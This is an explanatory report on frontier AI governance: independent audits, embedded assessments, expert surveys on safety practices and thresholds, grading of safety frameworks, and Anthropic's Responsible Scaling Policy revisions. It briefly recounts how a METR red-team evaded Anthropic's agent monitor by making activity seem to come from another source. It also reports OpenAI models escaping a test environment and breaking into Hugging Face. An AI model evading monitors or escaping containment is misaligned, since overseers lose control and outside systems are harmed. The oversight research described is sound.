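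The report proposes that independent auditors verify what frontier developers claim about safety and security. It covers the company as a whole, because an auditor could approve a well-behaved public chatbot and miss a riskier model that only employees use. How much confidence an audit deserves depends on its access, which Brundage and colleagues divide into four levels:

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can still miss |
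|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an external interface, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months or longer | Some of the model's internal workings, sample logs, records of computing use, incidents, staff interviews | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | All models in full, any process or decision, relevant internal messages | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
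| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. By their very rough estimate, a level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the top two levels might cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered those two levels not yet feasible.

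To keep auditors independent, the report proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, making auditors disclose conflicts of interest, and requiring a waiting period when people move between auditing and industry. An auditor's pay could not depend on the result. Auditors who want to be hired again would still have a reason to please the company, so the report calls for urgent work on ways to pay them that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit. To protect secrets, auditors could work at the company's offices or on its monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements, and only part of the audit team might see the most sensitive material.

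*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which lists Freund last among its eight authors, describes a more specific arrangement. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access to a company's internal systems and practices, usually while working in its offices. They should have about the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers (who work on making models behave as intended), including access to software, documents and staff. The paper concentrates on how companies use AI themselves: whether they monitor their AI agents properly, whether the agents can get around restrictions, and whether the models behave as intended throughout training and use.

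This proposal has the best evidence of any in this section, because somebody has tried it. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The system covered only activity it recognised as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting made an agent's activity seem to come from somewhere else, so the system stopped monitoring it. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents' helpers unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day.

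A second assessment in July and August was less satisfactory. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from their report.

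Charnock and colleagues want stronger terms. The evaluators would stay at the company continuously, publish a detailed report at least every three months and control its contents. The company could remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluators would state whether a removal affected their conclusions. They would disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties to the company. Their colleagues outside the company would periodically review their findings, because people who share an office for years tend to become friendly. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would use company laptops, have their activity logged, face limits on taking copies away and wait before joining a competitor.

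An internal auditor with full access could also have found the flaws at Anthropic. Outsiders who work at several companies can compare their practices, which an internal auditor rarely can. They can also judge whether internal audit is doing its job and tell the public what they found, while an internal auditor reports to the board. But internal auditors don't have to negotiate access each time, and a company may be more willing to show its worst problems to its own staff. A court can also order a company to disclose an outside reviewer's findings, as when a judge made Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Freund's papers treat internal audit and outside review as complements, which seems right.

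Amodei has publicly committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman has done the same for OpenAI. Unlike inspections in some other industries, embedded assessments are still voluntary, so a company can narrow the access or end it. American law doesn't allow meat companies to slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant. Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but not to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take serious unresolved problems to a government body, but concede that this may be difficult to arrange while companies can refuse.

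## Expert surveys and reviews of company safety policies

As long as companies can refuse outside evaluators, the public has to rely mostly on weaker evidence, such as what experts think the companies should do and what the companies have promised in writing. Freund was the lead author of two expert surveys, and he and his colleagues have reviewed the safety frameworks that companies publish.

### The 2023 survey of safety practices

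In spring 2023, before any AI company had published a safety framework, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts which practices they already supported (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). They invited 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, and 51 responded. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The median respondent took 11 minutes.

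The respondents agreed with almost all of the practices. On average, 85.2% agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed, and the mean score was 1.39. Support reached 98% for assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits of models, restricting how people can use the models, and hiring external red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

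The practice that most respondents disagreed with (16.2%) was avoiding the deployment of models much more capable than any existing one, followed by letting researchers from rival companies examine a model before deployment (15.4%). Only one practice, notifying other companies before deploying a powerful model, lacked majority support.

Company respondents gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than people from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16), but they were less supportive of some practices that would restrict them. They rated pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities at 1.4, compared with 1.9 from everyone else. They rated notifying a government before deployment at 0.5, compared with 1.5 from academics. None of the differences on single practices was statistically significant, since the groups had only 25, 13 and 13 members. The difference in overall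 averages was significant, but the test overstated its certainty by treating every rating as a separate observation, although each person gave dozens.

Enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks under one framework, received the most "don't know" answers (25.5%). Freund and colleagues suspect that many respondents had never heard of the frameworks given as examples, and admit that they should have explained the practice better. Internal audit, which Freund has argued for at length, came 36th out of 50 with a score of 1.3. Many AI experts seem to have been unfamiliar with the risk management tools he wanted to borrow, or less enthusiastic about them.

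Schuett and colleagues hand-picked the sample, so the 85.2% applies to these respondents and not to AI researchers in general. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. They concede that they probably favoured experts they knew, that the people who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't, and that engineers from aviation or nuclear power would have been useful additions.

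The ready-made statements also made it easy to agree. Few people object to "appropriate" safety restrictions, because each reader can decide what is appropriate. One respondent might want a pause when a model can help design a virus, and another when it can write convincing scam emails, yet both would agree with the same statement. Schuett and colleagues think the abstract wording probably raised agreement, but they consider this useful because others can work out the details of practices that have broad support. They didn't ask respondents for their reasons or specify when companies should start each practice.

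The survey is good evidence that a well-informed group approved of these ideas. It doesn't show whether the practices reduce risk, what they cost or whether companies follow them. Respondents could approve of all 50 without choosing among them, while a company has to decide which ones deserve its staff and time. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports answers to a more useful question, whether certain measures would reduce risk. But its respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, the company carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it, so their answers are opinions about how the measures would work under ideal conditions.

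Several of the most popular practices have since become common. METR (2025) found that company policies included tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards for deployment and conditions for halting development. The EU has made one of the practices law by requiring evaluations of the most capable models. The yearly audit in Illinois is less than respondents endorsed, which was an audit before each deployment of a powerful model. It is hard to credit the survey with much of this, because companies were already assessing risks before deployment and using red teams in 2023. The ranking was also a poor guide to later priorities. Treating a company's internal use of its models like a public deployment came 45th, but by 2026 Freund was co-writing proposals for outside assessments of internal use.

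### The survey on thresholds

Freund's second survey was about thresholds, the limits at which a company should do more about a risk. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, mostly from the OECD's network, and 166 took part in autumn 2024. The sample was larger than in 2023 and more evenly divided between academia, government, business and civil society. The survey had 98 statements under 13 questions, such as who should set thresholds and what should happen when a system exceeds one. It covered risk and capability thresholds, limits on training compute (the computation used to train a model) and "red lines", which are capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

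This time some statements contradicted each other, so respondents couldn't sensibly agree with all of them. The results are more informative for that reason:

| Statement | Mean score (-2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further before deploying it if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
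| Governments alone should set thresholds | -0.42 |
| There should be a single training compute threshold | -0.53 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | -0.67 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds now, and governments later | -1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | -1.43 |

Respondents didn't want companies to have sole control, even for a transition period. They disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by training compute, and nearly as much about whether capability thresholds should determine when a company pauses development.

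Private-sector respondents disagreed with the others about a central idea in Freund's paper with Koessler and Anderljung, that companies should derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Private-sector respondents rated it -0.08, and everyone else rated it 0.70. The private sector also opposed using compute thresholds to identify systems for further scrutiny (-0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). Only about 25 private-sector respondents finished the survey, and some of them may not have worked for AI developers. With 98 statements to compare, a few such differences would appear by chance.

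Schuett and colleagues point out that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, so the questions may have implied that they are. Some participants also raised this. In a parallel public consultation with 45 participants, one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm.

Companies still haven't achieved what respondents wanted most. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies' published capability thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed one.

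### Grading safety frameworks

Thresholds are only part of a safety framework, and frameworks differ in other ways too. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, for example, xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most other developers. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose grading each framework from A to F on seven criteria, which fall into three groups:

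- **Effectiveness:** whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it allows for uncertainty.
- **Adherence:** how hard the commitments are to meet, how likely the company is to keep them, and whether the staff responsible have enough power.
- **Assurance:** whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them, and whether third parties examine the framework.

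Grading effectiveness separately from adherence is useful because a promise to stop all work at the first sign of danger could get an A for effectiveness but an F for adherence if the company is unlikely to keep it. Alaga and colleagues suggest that outside experts assign the grades through surveys or Delphi studies, or that auditors do so with access to confidential information. They hope public grades will make companies compete to have the best framework.

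They graded five invented frameworks but no real ones. They also admit that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to tell six grades apart, and that the rubric gives all criteria equal weight. Other groups publish grades of real companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again had the highest overall grade, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

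### Measuring risk against competitors

One provision could undo much of a framework's effectiveness. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief that Freund co-wrote, examined how companies use marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the models available in a certain year, or the company's own previous model. At least six of the 13 organisations with a safety framework referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. In October 2025, their policies were as follows:

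| Company | How competitors' models matter |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. It would then argue for US regulation. |
| OpenAI | It may lower them if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must announce this, stay more protective than the competitor and not meaningfully increase overall risk. |
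| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security if its model can do little more than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | A model counts as critical only if a threat scenario wouldn't occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download. |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

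Meta's test has an odd consequence if taken literally. If two companies' models can each enable the same attack, neither is critical.

There is a good case for using marginal risk, because it avoids having to estimate the total risk of a catastrophe, which is difficult. If a model that anyone can download already gives working instructions for an attack, a company that blocks the same instructions in its own chatbot may annoy customers and stop few attackers. Strict safeguards also cost money and take time, which matters if less careful competitors are close behind. Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally sensible, but they object to using a competitor as the baseline. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because more people had died on a rival's flights.

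To justify lower safeguards, a company would have to know that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold. It would know much less about someone else's model, especially because companies keep some safeguards secret.

The company would also have to show that lowering its safeguards doesn't add meaningful risk. Lowering them may do so even if the competitor's model is worse. An attacker may not know about the competitor's model, may find it hard to use, or may get more help from the two models together than from either alone. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of users who receive it. And if each unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%.

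Small increases in risk can also accumulate, which Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" effect. For example, suppose six companies take turns relaxing their safeguards, and each accepts a 5% increase over the total risk at the time. The total is 34% higher after one round and has more than tripled after four. Nobody notices because each company's baseline already includes the earlier increases. Comparing every model with those available in 2023 would reveal the total increase.

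Standards could also fall all at once if one careless company gives the others an excuse to lower theirs. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor helps, but a third company could then use OpenAI's lowered safeguards as its own baseline.

Freund and his co-authors warn that an AI company might be liable for harm that would have happened even without it. They give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable. An AI company that recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then weakened them would also find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

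Williams and colleagues predict this erosion from what the policies permit, and give no example of a company that has lowered its safeguards for this reason. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises the same concern about collective weakening. It also criticises phrases such as "may consider", which leave a company free to decide whether to pause.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

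Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and replaced it with a very different version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on GovAI's website, Williams and Freund call this the most significant update yet. The old policy implied that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, whatever its competitors did, but version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

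Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits to its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it now only recommends, as an industry standard, security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Since October 2024, a footnote had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. But the old policy started from strict future safeguards that Anthropic could relax, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic strengthens if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

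Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. The Roadmap lists public but non-binding safety goals.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on all developers. It argues that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It also says the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This was already a practical problem two weeks before the change, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and more subjective than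 it would like.

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, that other companies would weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They also thought it should have made more unconditional commitments and pushed harder for regulation.

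They became more positive after studying the policy. They praised the Risk Reports for covering some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and the Roadmap for making progress easier to check. They welcomed Anthropic's promise to try to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. Above all, they thought it better to be honest than to leave in place a promise Anthropic wouldn't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

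Williams and Freund compare three options: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise but using the exception, or dropping the promise openly. A fourth option would have been to keep the pause as the default and let only the board and an outside body approve exceptions. Version 3.0 already requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, when marginal risk is part of the case for going ahead. Williams and Freund also accept much of the reasoning about competitors that they had warned about in their brief four months earlier. The two positions are compatible, since the brief did not reject such reasoning outright, but they are noticeably more forgiving of it in the commentary.

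In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended the new policy as an improvement and said the old one had harmful effects that few people understood.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since then. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause, and version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, which partly addresses the problem of Anthropic assessing its own work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, but only while the lead lasts. Anthropic also concedes that the scenario that motivated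 the rewrite, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

Williams and Freund had said that much would depend on how Anthropic carried out the new policy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers both public and unreleased models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished in October, almost three months early, an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, though the judgment that it had met the goal was Anthropic's own.

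Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has since stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause on November 30 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. Anthropic was evidently more willing to pause than Williams and Freund had expected, even without the old promise. But that promise also covered training, while this pause covers only general release.
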